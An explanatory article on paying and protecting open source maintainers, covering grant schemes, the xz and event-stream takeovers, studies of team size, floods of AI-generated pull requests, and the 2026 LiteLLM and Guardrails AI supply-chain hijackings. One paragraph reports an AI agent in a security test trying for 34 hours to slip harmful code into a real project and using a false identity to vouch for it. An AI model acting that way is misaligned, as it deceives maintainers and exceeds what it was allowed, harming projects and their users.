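In March 2026, the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined AWS, GitHub, Google and Microsoft in giving $12.5 million, the Linux Foundation announced. Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money, which should help maintainers deal with the many flaws that AI tools now find. Several of the donors make the models behind those tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", though he thought the OpenSSF could help maintainers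 sort the reports. OpenAI also supports paid positions for maintainers of the programming language Rust, according to the Rust Foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence*.

These sums are small compared with what companies spend on services they can sell. IBM has committed 400 times the amount of the March grant to Project Lightwell, its subscription service for tested patches, although that money covers a commercial business as well as work on open code.

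Germany has paid for open source maintenance since 2022 through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund combines a small payment with security training. The software company Sentry's Open Source Pledge asks companies to pay maintainers $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Vlad Miricioiu, who worked on the pledge, said in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that companies send the money directly to maintainers or foundations.

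| Fund or scheme | Who pays | Sum | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative (2014) | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others | $5.4 million raised in two months | OpenSSL and other shared projects |
| Alpha-Omega | AWS, Google, Microsoft | $4.5 million or $6 million in 2024 | Mostly foundations, registries and large projects |
| Linux Foundation grants (March 2026) | Seven technology and AI companies | $12.5 million | Security work through Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF |
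| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | More than €23 million by late 2024 | About 60 open technologies |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | GitHub and partner companies | $1.25 million at its launch in 2024 | $10,000 for each project |
| Open Source Pledge | Companies that join | $7.2 million by October 2026 | Maintainers and foundations the companies choose |

Some companies offer labour instead of money. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security vendor Chainguard, combines duplicate reports and sends maintainers fixes in batches. By June 2026 it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). This suits projects short of time, provided the patches are good enough that checking them takes less work than writing them.

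Package registries may also receive more money. In September the OpenSSF's governing board called for more support from companies that rely on them, and GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype signed its pledge. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* that downloads from the main registries are growing by 30% to 50% a year. The OpenSSF also expects new releases to rise to three to five times their current number as developers fix the flaws that AI finds. On those figures, the registries will need more money just to maintain their present level of checking.

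### Two posts at the Python Software Foundation

One Alpha-Omega grant has already helped a guardrail library indirectly. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway that Guardrails AI depends on. Two employees of the Python Software Foundation, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, worked with LiteLLM's maintainers to remove the malicious releases, replace access tokens and publish more safely. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing. Alpha-Omega supports both employees' posts, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*.

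One of the fund's grants, for $160,000, continued Larson's post as the foundation's security developer. Its stated purposes were work on lists of software components, Python's release process and improvements to the security response team. They did not include helping the maintainers of a hijacked AI gateway, but because the grant paid for a person instead of a single piece of work, someone with the right knowledge was available when the attack came.

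The two paid posts did not prevent the hijacking, which began with a leaked token outside PyPI. Users share the credit for the response, since their thirteen reports alerted PyPI. It quarantined the package 72 minutes after the first report, when the bad versions had been available for two and a half hours. The clean-up would probably have taken longer with fewer paid staff, but there is no record of a similar attack on PyPI without them for comparison.

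### The count behind "nearly half"

*Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, October 2026) reported that nearly half of critical open source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. The figure appears to come from *The people holding up the internet*, an illustrated web page that Sheets.works published earlier that month. Heer (2026), in *The People Holding Up the Internet*, pointed out that the page names no author, but Linux Stans credits it to a Reddit user called Mastbubbles.

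The author downloaded the full history of 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers depend on, and counted each project's regular contributors. A regular contributor was anyone who made at least ten changes between 7 October 2025 and 7 October 2026, excluding automated accounts and merges, which combine existing changes. Eleven projects (48%) had one or two regular contributors. "Nearly half" is therefore accurate for these 23 projects, but they are too few and too similar to represent all critical software.

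The count is also a poor measure of pay. The author checked the Sovereign Tech Agency, Alpha-Omega, Open Collective and GitHub Sponsors, and found no grant or sponsorship for eight of the projects. None of these sources would show a salary from an employer. One developer runs libjpeg-turbo, which opens JPEG images on Android phones, as a small business.

Sudo, a program that grants administrator rights on Macs and Linux servers, has funding but still only one regular developer. Todd Miller, who has maintained it since the early 1990s, wrote in February 2026 that he was looking for a sponsor. After The Register covered his appeal, the project's budget on the donation site Open Collective rose to about $61,700 a year. That may keep Miller working on sudo, but it would hardly pay for a second experienced developer.

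Larger samples suggest that small teams are common. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits dans deux tiers* (2026) cites a study called Census III, in which four or fewer developers make 80% of the changes in 64% of the most widely used projects. BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* quotes a 2025 analysis in which about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages had a single maintainer. These figures give an idea of how many people a funding scheme would have to reach, but they don't show that paying maintainers would make the packages safer.

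### Famous projects and short grants

Critics argue that grants go to projects that are already well known. Alpha-Omega's lists support this, since they include Node.js, the Linux kernel and the Eclipse Foundation. Sonar's *xz tidelift and paying the maintainers* argues that existing support reaches operating systems and the biggest development tools but leaves "a huge number of relatively untouched packages" in between. Sonar sells a service that pays the maintainers of such packages, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

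Companies also have trouble working out whom to pay. Miricioiu recalled that firms interested in the Open Source Pledge asked him whom they depended on. He began scanning their dependencies, but the results had gaps. Some programs contain compiled copies of other people's code that don't appear in any dependency list, and it is often hard to tell whether a project still has an active maintainer. A company that can't identify its smaller dependencies will naturally give to the projects it already knows.

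But obscure projects do get some grants. In June 2026 the Dutch foundation NLnet announced awards to 67 projects under an EU programme (*67 Open Technology Projects awarded NGI grants*, 2026), including OWASP dep-scan, a tool that checks a program's dependencies for known flaws. Grants to registries can also help packages that no funder has heard of, as the help for LiteLLM showed. Registry grants probably do more to stop hijackings than to fix ordinary bugs, because registry staff can't review and maintain every package they host.

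Short grants are a harder problem. The companies behind the Core Infrastructure Initiative pledged three years of funding, while a library may stay in use for decades. Some funders do renew. *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, a post by the Python maintainer hugovk, describes returning to the German agency's fellowship programme in 2026, and Alpha-Omega has continued to fund the Python security position. But a maintainer deciding whether to leave a permanent job can't count on renewal, which was Thomas Depierre's objection to grants. Funding a position at a foundation reduces the risk somewhat, since the foundation can look for another donor while the employee keeps working.

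### The argument in Europe

European officials had reason to discuss funding in November 2026. Some internal services at EU institutions had gone offline after an AI-assisted cyberattack, and security agencies had warned a month earlier about serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Politico Europe interviewed more than a dozen people who work on cybersecurity or maintain the internet's shared code. According to an extract on Slashdot, Robin Bender Ginn, who runs the OpenJS Foundation for JavaScript projects, told Politico, "We're running on fumes." Some interviewees hoped the attacks would lead governments to step in, but many others doubted it.

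One possible response is the EU Sovereign Tech Fund, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is piloting to support critical open source projects across the EU. Until 30 November, the agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* invited developers worldwide to name one to three important technologies and describe their problems. The answers will help the agency choose priorities, but it says that naming a project does not guarantee investment.

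*EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brussels is considering a much larger fund with a confusingly similar name. The fund is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology. An equity fund buys shares in companies, and a volunteer project has no shares to sell. The European Commission's *The EU Open Source Strategy* also focuses on promoting European open alternatives to foreign proprietary products. Both policies could produce new software without paying anyone to maintain the older packages it depends on.

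### Grants for guardrail libraries

It is unclear whether any of these funds has directly supported a guardrail library. In October 2026 Alpha-Omega (2026) announced the results of an audit it had funded of vLLM, a program that runs language models but doesn't check what they do. Alpha-Omega also worked with the security firm Ada Logics and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits, on a review of 25 open source AI projects, according to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report*. Those projects may have included a guardrail library.

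The best-known guardrail libraries have owners who can afford to maintain them, so a grant would do more for the volunteers behind a fork of LLM Guard, or for the author of a small package that several guardrail libraries use. Such packages might also suit the European pilot, because its survey covers reusable components and excludes software that only one vendor's customers use.

The Open Secure AI Alliance could become another source of support. It aims to build an "open defense stack for agents" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*), and it joined the Linux Foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Shared projects would then be hosted outside any one company, but they would still need members willing to pay maintainers after the launch.

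ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit created to build and maintain free safety software. It started in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, from philanthropies and companies including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. That is nearly $7 million a year, more than Alpha-Omega gave to all its recipients in 2024 by either of its figures. ROOST's tools help online platforms find and review harmful content, so most of them don't control what an AI agent may do. But ROOST has worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that judges text against a policy the developer writes, and a guardrail library could use it as one of its checks.

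A body like ROOST can employ people to maintain a tool without first finding a customer who wants a new feature, and Marquess wanted the same for OpenSSL. It also has no paid product to favor over the free one. But ROOST's first budget runs only until about 2029, and its tools are too new for anyone to know whether this arrangement leads to fewer serious flaws than maintenance by a company or volunteers.

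## Are small teams easier to take over?

Paying maintainers gives them more time to work on a library, but users also have to trust them and anyone they later let in. Maintainers usually choose their own helpers and successors, and few can check who those people are. In the best-known example, a trusted newcomer added a backdoor to xz, hidden code that lets an outsider into a computer. The case proves that such a takeover is possible, but it is much harder to show that small teams are more likely to suffer one.

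### A helper for xz

Many Linux systems include xz, which Lasse Collin had maintained for more than a decade. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox compiled from public emails and code records, follows the attack from October 2021. That month, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. Jia Tan then sent more changes, which look harmless even in hindsight.

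In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin had not accepted one of Jia Tan's changes, although he had accepted four others. In May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

The complaints became harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

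The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks somebody probably invented these people to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published their first release and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing of xz. The version with the backdoor came out 11 months later, on 24 February 2024. Collin still trusted his colleague on 20 March, when he sent the Linux kernel developers a change that listed himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the kernel's xz code.

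Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because logins had become slow on machines running a development version of Debian, a widely used Linux system. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to the xz project itself.

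The first backdoored version had been public for 34 days when Freund posted his warning on 29 March. Few Linux systems had adopted it, and most of those were pre-release versions. Schneier wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that the backdoor was weeks away from being included in Debian and Red Hat Linux. The Intercept (2024) credited Freund with averting "a large-scale security catastrophe".

The discovery partly supports Eric Raymond's argument for open code, because an outsider noticed the problem and could trace it to its source. But Freund was investigating slow logins, and nobody had asked him to review xz. Debian's packagers had accepted the bad version within two days. Red Hat systems had begun to show errors in early March, and Jia Tan responded with a second bad version that appeared to fix them. Professional testing had found a symptom, but the people investigating it still relied on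 the attacker to explain it.

### An email to Dominic Tarr

The attacker who took over event-stream in 2018 needed far less patience. Dominic Tarr had written the small JavaScript package for fun and had made his last significant contribution in 2014, according to the software writer Hillel Wayne. Almost 4,000 other packages used it, directly or through another package. iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer* reported more than two million downloads a week. Tarr no longer used the package himself, and he agreed when a stranger using the name right9ctrl emailed to offer to take it over.

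On 9 September the new maintainer added a dependency that carried malicious code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). npm's security team heard about it on 26 November, eleven weeks later, and removed it that day. The code was meant to steal from large accounts in Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, and did nothing in other programs, which may help explain why it went unnoticed. Copay's makers confirmed that several public versions of the app contained the code, after at first believing that none did.

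Many people blamed Tarr. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) replied that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package" once it stops being fun. He compared it to a restaurant job where he washed dishes so well that the owners made him a cook, with much more responsibility for 50 cents more an hour. A popular package brought even more responsibility and no pay rise. Sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common among JavaScript developers for years, and Tarr wrote that right9ctrl "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me".

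Tarr suggested that companies could pay maintainers and use only packages that somebody definitely maintains, or that people who depend on a package could help to maintain it. He preferred the second option, but Jia Tan seemed to be giving xz that kind of help.

### What the two cases share

Collin and Tarr were both unpaid, and each controlled a widely used package that he no longer had much time or enthusiasm for. Each was able to give publishing rights to a newcomer without anyone else's agreement, and did so without knowing who the newcomer really was. The newcomers could then release new versions without independent review.

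Tarr gave event-stream to a stranger, while Collin had more than a year of Jia Tan's good work to judge by, which is as much as most volunteer projects could ask for. A rule that newcomers must prove themselves first would have stopped the event-stream handover as it happened, but Jia Tan would have met that requirement.

Requiring a second maintainer would not have protected xz. The project went from one maintainer to two when Jia Tan joined, so anyone who rated projects by counting maintainers would have considered it safer in 2023 than in 2021. A second maintainer reduces the risk only if they are independent of the first and review each release before users get it.

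The same conditions are extremely common in projects that nobody has attacked. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the registry records of about 1.5 million JavaScript packages in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) and found an average of 1.7 maintainers each. Almost 59% of the packages had gone two years without an update. The 5,000 most popular packages have only slightly larger teams, with an average of 2.83 maintainers according to *Small World with High Risks* (2019). If about half of the most downloaded packages have a single maintainer, as a 2025 analysis found, then about half of all takeovers would involve a single maintainer even if team size made no difference.

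Zahan and colleagues proposed overloaded maintainers as a warning sign and used event-stream as their example. In their data, 62% of its original maintainer's packages were inactive. But the people they classed as overloaded owned 9,871 of the 14,892 popular packages in the study. A warning sign that applies to two thirds of popular packages doesn't help a developer much in choosing between them.

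Volunteer projects need handovers to continue after their authors lose interest, and many handovers turn out well, including the one that gave Raymond fetchmail's predecessor. npm compared event-stream with koa-router, whose maintainer had offered it for sale. npm's staff told him that this broke their rules, but the package still went to a new maintainer. npm knew of no malicious release afterwards, but it still considered the transfer a risk.

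xz and event-stream are famous because the attacks worked and someone then discovered them. A maintainer who ignores a suspicious offer of help rarely makes the news, and nobody can count takeovers that remain undiscovered. The attackers may also have chosen their targets for reasons unrelated to team size, since xz is part of so many Linux systems and event-stream was a way to reach a Bitcoin wallet. The two cases are good evidence of how an attacker can exploit a lone maintainer, but nobody can use them to work out how much safer a team of five would be.

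### Studies of team size and security

Too few cases like xz are known for statistical analysis, so researchers have mostly studied whether larger groups make fewer accidental mistakes. Their results offer little support for adding developers to every project.

Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, contrasted Raymond's view that bugs are easier to find when many people look at the code with a warning from Fred Brooks, who wrote a well-known book on managing software projects. Brooks argued that each additional developer also adds training and communication, which can use up the time the newcomer was supposed to save. Meneely examined the Linux kernel, PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and found that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a security flaw discovered after release. An earlier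 study, summarised in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022), found that files changed by at least nine developers were 16 times as likely to have a flaw as those changed by fewer.

The extra developers may not have caused the flaws, because large and complicated files need more people to work on them and also contain more mistakes. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* partly addressed this problem by allowing for file size in its analysis of 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open source browser on which Google's Chrome is based. Files that more people had reviewed were still more likely to be vulnerable. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing vulnerabilities, so experience seems to have helped more than the number of reviewers.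 A two-person guardrail project may therefore benefit more from one reviewer who knows security than from ten who don't.

Larger groups don't necessarily maintain software better. Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, looked for Debian packages whose quality was low relative to their importance. Packages with more contributors were more likely to have this problem, and those with an official maintenance team did no better than the rest. Important packages in poor condition may attract more contributors, which would produce the same pattern even if every contributor improved the code.

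*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) offers some evidence in favor of larger teams. The study covered about 146,000 npm packages, 22,000 of which had data on how long they took to replace a dependency with a known flaw. Larger, newer projects with more contributors and more downloads were quicker. This may be because a larger team is more likely to have somebody available when the fix comes out. Popularity could also explain it, since a project with many users gets more complaints about outdated dependencies.

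None of these studies measured deliberate takeovers, and most of them counted contributors instead of maintainers. Large groups of maintainers are also vulnerable, because an attacker needs to deceive or steal from only one of them. Zahan and colleagues therefore treated "too many maintainers" as another warning sign. The 1% of packages with the most maintainers averaged 32. The researchers cited the packages rc and coa, in which an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious code. Both packages had fewer maintainers after the attack.

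Of the 470 developers who answered the researchers' survey, fewer than 20% agreed that having many maintainers was a sign of weakness, and more than 40% disagreed. One wrote that having many was fine "as long as they are known people to you". Several suggested warning users when a package changes owner or gains a new maintainer. Such warnings would have applied to both xz and event-stream, but users would also get them for every honest handover and might soon learn to ignore them.

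Team size may affect the type of attack more than the total risk. A tired sole maintainer can hand a project to a stranger without consulting anyone, while someone on a team of thirty would probably ask who the stranger was. But a team of thirty also has thirty accounts to protect, and attackers often skip persuasion. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs twelve attacks in which the attackers published with stolen credentials.

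The most useful thing to know about a guardrail library is probably whether one person can publish a release alone. A company such as NVIDIA knows who its employees are and can require two of them to approve each version. Companies may not do this, however, and the same personal account appears on twelve of Guardrails AI's packages. The author of a small dependency may have nobody else to approve a release. Such an author is also more likely to welcome a stranger's offer of help, and most such offers are genuine.

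### More work for the same reviewers

Overload made Collin easier to pressure, and AI has since given many maintainers more to review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, has documented this in detail. At first, people used AI to generate worthless security reports in the hope of a reward. LWN reported that Stenberg asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open new accounts. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

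From March onwards, the reports then became both more frequent and better, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). Most reports still don't lead to a security fix. Of the seven new reports counted in Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April, one was a real vulnerability. The others also took up the time of the security team, which has seven members, according to Stenberg's slides (2026).

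Unlike Collin in 2022, Stenberg works on curl full time and has colleagues to help him, but the strain he describes sounds similar. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. He also wrote that he was "jealous of those projects that shipped a horrible bug" and then received money to hire engineers, as OpenSSL did after Heartbleed.

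Maintainers also have more proposed code changes, known as pull requests, to review. At Apache DataFusion, a database project, the number waiting for a decision rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October (Lamb, 2026, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*). The monthly number of first-time contributors more than tripled between June and October, and one account submitted twelve changes in less than three hours. Lamb, who reviews code for the project, thinks most of the new contributions came from short instructions to AI coding tools, with little or no human checking, and so took much less effort to create than to review.

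*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The number of these changes rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers accepted very few and usually closed them within three days. Contributors disclosed using AI in only 14% of cases. The study can't show how much machine-written code maintainers accepted without recognising it. The fall after May may mean only that the code had become harder to recognise or that maintainers had stopped labelling it.

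In a Linux Foundation survey, the largest open source projects had the worst problem with AI slop, and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). A big project can share the work, but a lone maintainer who falls behind has nobody to pass it to. There are no good figures for open source as a whole because each project governs itself, according to the Association for Computing Machinery article that Zorz summarised.

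AI can also take some work off maintainers. The same article cites 72 security fixes that Google's CodeMender agent contributed to open source projects between April and October 2025. But Lamb wrote in December 2026 that he knew of no valuable production system that AI agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

Newcomers can now produce dozens of plausible changes with little effort, so maintainers can infer less about a person from a long list of contributions. For a project worried about takeovers, this may be as serious as the extra work. Lamb used to assume that anyone who had learned enough about DataFusion to contribute was committed to the project and deserved a careful review, and Collin trusted Jia Tan for much the same reason.

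GitHub lets maintainers accept pull requests only from people they have already approved. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that this reduces the volume of pull requests but doesn't solve the trust problem, because the malicious version of xz came from an account the project had already approved. The setting could even keep a small team small, since a newcomer who can't submit changes will find it hard to become the second reviewer the project needs.

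An AI agent has already tried to deceive a maintainer without being told to. During a security test in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a real open source project, and when a bystander objected publicly, it used a false identity to vouch for the code, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and the UK's AI Security Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). The institute had run the test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and it could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

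## Does company backing protect a package?

Unlike Lasse Collin and Dominic Tarr, a company can pay several people to guard its releases. But in 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two company-backed AI packages: LiteLLM in March and October, and Guardrails AI in May. The attackers had stolen credentials that gave them access, so they didn't need to win anybody's trust.

### A scanner and a publishing token

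The release pipeline at BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, used Trivy, an open source security scanner, to look for known flaws. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), gave three reasons why this went wrong. They had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the pipeline picked up a compromised one. The scanner shared an environment with every other step in the pipeline. That environment held long-lived credentials, including the token for publishing to PyPI, so the scanner could read the token even though it only needed to read code.

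At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded the first of two credential-stealing versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The company later confirmed that no malicious code had reached the main branch of its GitHub repository, so anyone who read the code there would not have found it.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads before it quarantined the package, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Nobody reported a problem for the first 79 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is more likely to be right. LiteLLM also told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload.

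The number of victims is much less certain, because automated builds inflate the download count. Some people never chose to install LiteLLM. Someone who installed Guardrails AI that morning could have received the malicious version as a dependency.

*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by SOCRadar, which sells security monitoring, estimates that the breach may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations. But it dates 95% of those exposures to the days before the two bad versions appeared on PyPI, so the total is a poor guide to the harm those versions caused.

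According to LiteLLM, the attack did not affect users of its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway. Docker users were protected because the company had pinned the image's dependencies. The image is free, so in this case pinning protected users whether or not they paid.

The attackers, whom researchers call TeamPCP, also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) reports that they used it to silence the public disclosure, deface repositories and expose 70 of the company's private repositories within minutes. Many users would have looked for news of the attack on the project's own pages, which the attackers could edit.

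LiteLLM replaced its credentials and paused all releases. It hired Google's Mandiant to trace the source of the attack and the security firm Veria Labs to review the application and the pipeline. Staff compared releases back to version 1.78.0 with the code in the repository and found them clean. On 30 March, six days after the attack, the company published a clean version from a new pipeline that kept the scanner away from the release credentials. It also advertised for a security engineer and a pipeline engineer, and later offered rewards for reports of supply chain problems. Lawsuits also followed the attack.

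### A hijacked guardrail library

Seven weeks later, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours, according to the company's advisory. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the advisory and lists a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

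The advisory told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential on it, and search their GitHub accounts for automated jobs or repositories they had not authorised. It describes those affected as people who installed the version on 11 May. But 6 p.m. on 11 May in California was 2 a.m. on 12 May in London, so a European developer who searched only the logs for 11 May would have missed an installation made at that time.

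Guardrails AI also reported that it had seen no requests to its own infrastructure from the malicious version, and no evidence in its logs that user data had left through its systems. This is useful to people who had stored data with the company, but it doesn't show that anyone who ran 0.10.1 was safe. Malicious code on a customer's computer can send stolen data straight to the attacker without leaving a record in the company's logs.

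The company published a fuller account in its repository. According to the summary in *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, by the security vendor Gurucul, an attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to reach the company's publishing secrets. How the attacker got the token remains unclear.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* includes a second record that differs from the company's version. It attributes the attack to the takeover of a PyPI account and dates the discovery to 19 May. But it also mentions a compromised npm account and packages for drawing charts, which have nothing to do with Guardrails AI. The text probably describes another attack in the same campaign, so the company's version is more credible.

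The attacker could have obtained the token through the campaign itself. Google's open source security team, quoted in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), attributes the hijacking to a TeamPCP worm that steals credentials and then spreads to every package those credentials can reach. LiteLLM told its users that, also on 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages. An employee who had installed any infected package could have lost a token that way, but no public evidence confirms that this happened.

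Guardrails AI cancelled all the API keys for its own online services on 13 May, less than two days after the upload. When the advisory entered GitHub's database on 19 May, it listed no clean newer version, and users had to go back to 0.10.0. By 5 June they could move to 0.10.2, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026). Three months after that, Harvey bought the company and moved its team to other work, so the people who handled this attack may not be available for another one.

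### The key that nobody revoked

By October, LiteLLM had spent seven months working on security, but it lost control of its releases again. It had appointed a director of security and, in its monthly summaries, reported 89 security fixes in May, 38 in July and 79 in August.

On 27 May, somebody at the company put a settings file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed code changes. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

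The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their work. An account with limited rights would have been enough, but the company had used a token from the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, so whoever controlled the platform could get into every repository. The attacker soon had the tokens of two more engineers.

In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, a post for the security company Socket, Zanki (2026) found traces of the intruder in LiteLLM's repository from 11 days before the malicious release. LiteLLM's own staff had not noticed them.

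Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in the company's office approves it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the approval step so that it could publish more often and send fixes to older versions. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway. That is probably right, but removing it would have left another visible change in the company's records. They think the attacker used separate engineers' tokens to avoid notice. The relaxed rule therefore seems to have made the attack harder to notice, but the attack may well have succeeded without it.

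The compromised LiteLLM version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, just after five in the morning in California, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026). LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00 UTC, and PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23. The Docker images had been the safe choice in March, but this time they also contained the attackers' code. They stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

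LiteLLM first removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and assumed that the attacker had copied all of the company's credentials. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reported that the company's director of security told users on the first day that he did not yet know how the attacker had obtained the tokens. Two days later LiteLLM published a full timeline, including its own mistakes, and left the earlier, partly wrong updates online.

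In a later post, LiteLLM examined why its work after March did not prevent the October attack. Its own pipeline had built and signed the malicious version, so the signature was genuine. The company replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has signed releases without storing a permanent key that somebody could steal.

### Who noticed and who repaired the damage

| | LiteLLM, March | Guardrails AI, May | LiteLLM, October |
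|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 0.10.1 | 1.107.0 |
| What failed | A compromised scanner could read the publishing token | Somebody stole an employee's GitHub token | Nobody revoked a leaked key |
| Who noticed | Users | Security researchers | A researcher at Upwind |
| From upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | About 2 hours | 27 minutes |
| From upload to quarantine on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | No exact time published | 1 hour 44 minutes |
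| Downloads | More than 119,000 | No figure published | No figure published |
| What the owner changed | New pipeline, short-lived publishing tokens, outside reviewers | Cancelled API keys, clean version by 5 June | Replaced all credentials, new signing method |

Outsiders reported the problem each time. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages, and reports from those it trusts carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically. That happened in March to telnyx, another company's package attacked in the same campaign, although the quarantine still took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Researchers have good reason to watch popular packages regardless of who owns them, so a volunteer's library with as many downloads would probably get similar attention.

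The three hijackings were also easier to spot than the xz backdoor, which stayed public for 34 days. Jia Tan had spent years making their changes look normal. The 2026 attackers added credential-stealing code to packages that had never contained any, and automated scanners look for that kind of change. A company's staff might do no better than a volunteer against a patient insider.

Company backing mattered more after someone had reported an attack. LiteLLM could hire investigators, check months of old releases and build a new pipeline within a week. The typical weekend maintainer Thomas Depierre describes, who has an hour or two a month, could hardly have finished replacing the credentials. At event-stream, the active maintainer was the attacker, and npm's staff had to remove the malicious code. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, gives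 LiteLLM credit for its response in October but considers the underlying weaknesses structural. He also notes that nobody yet knows how many systems installed the bad version.

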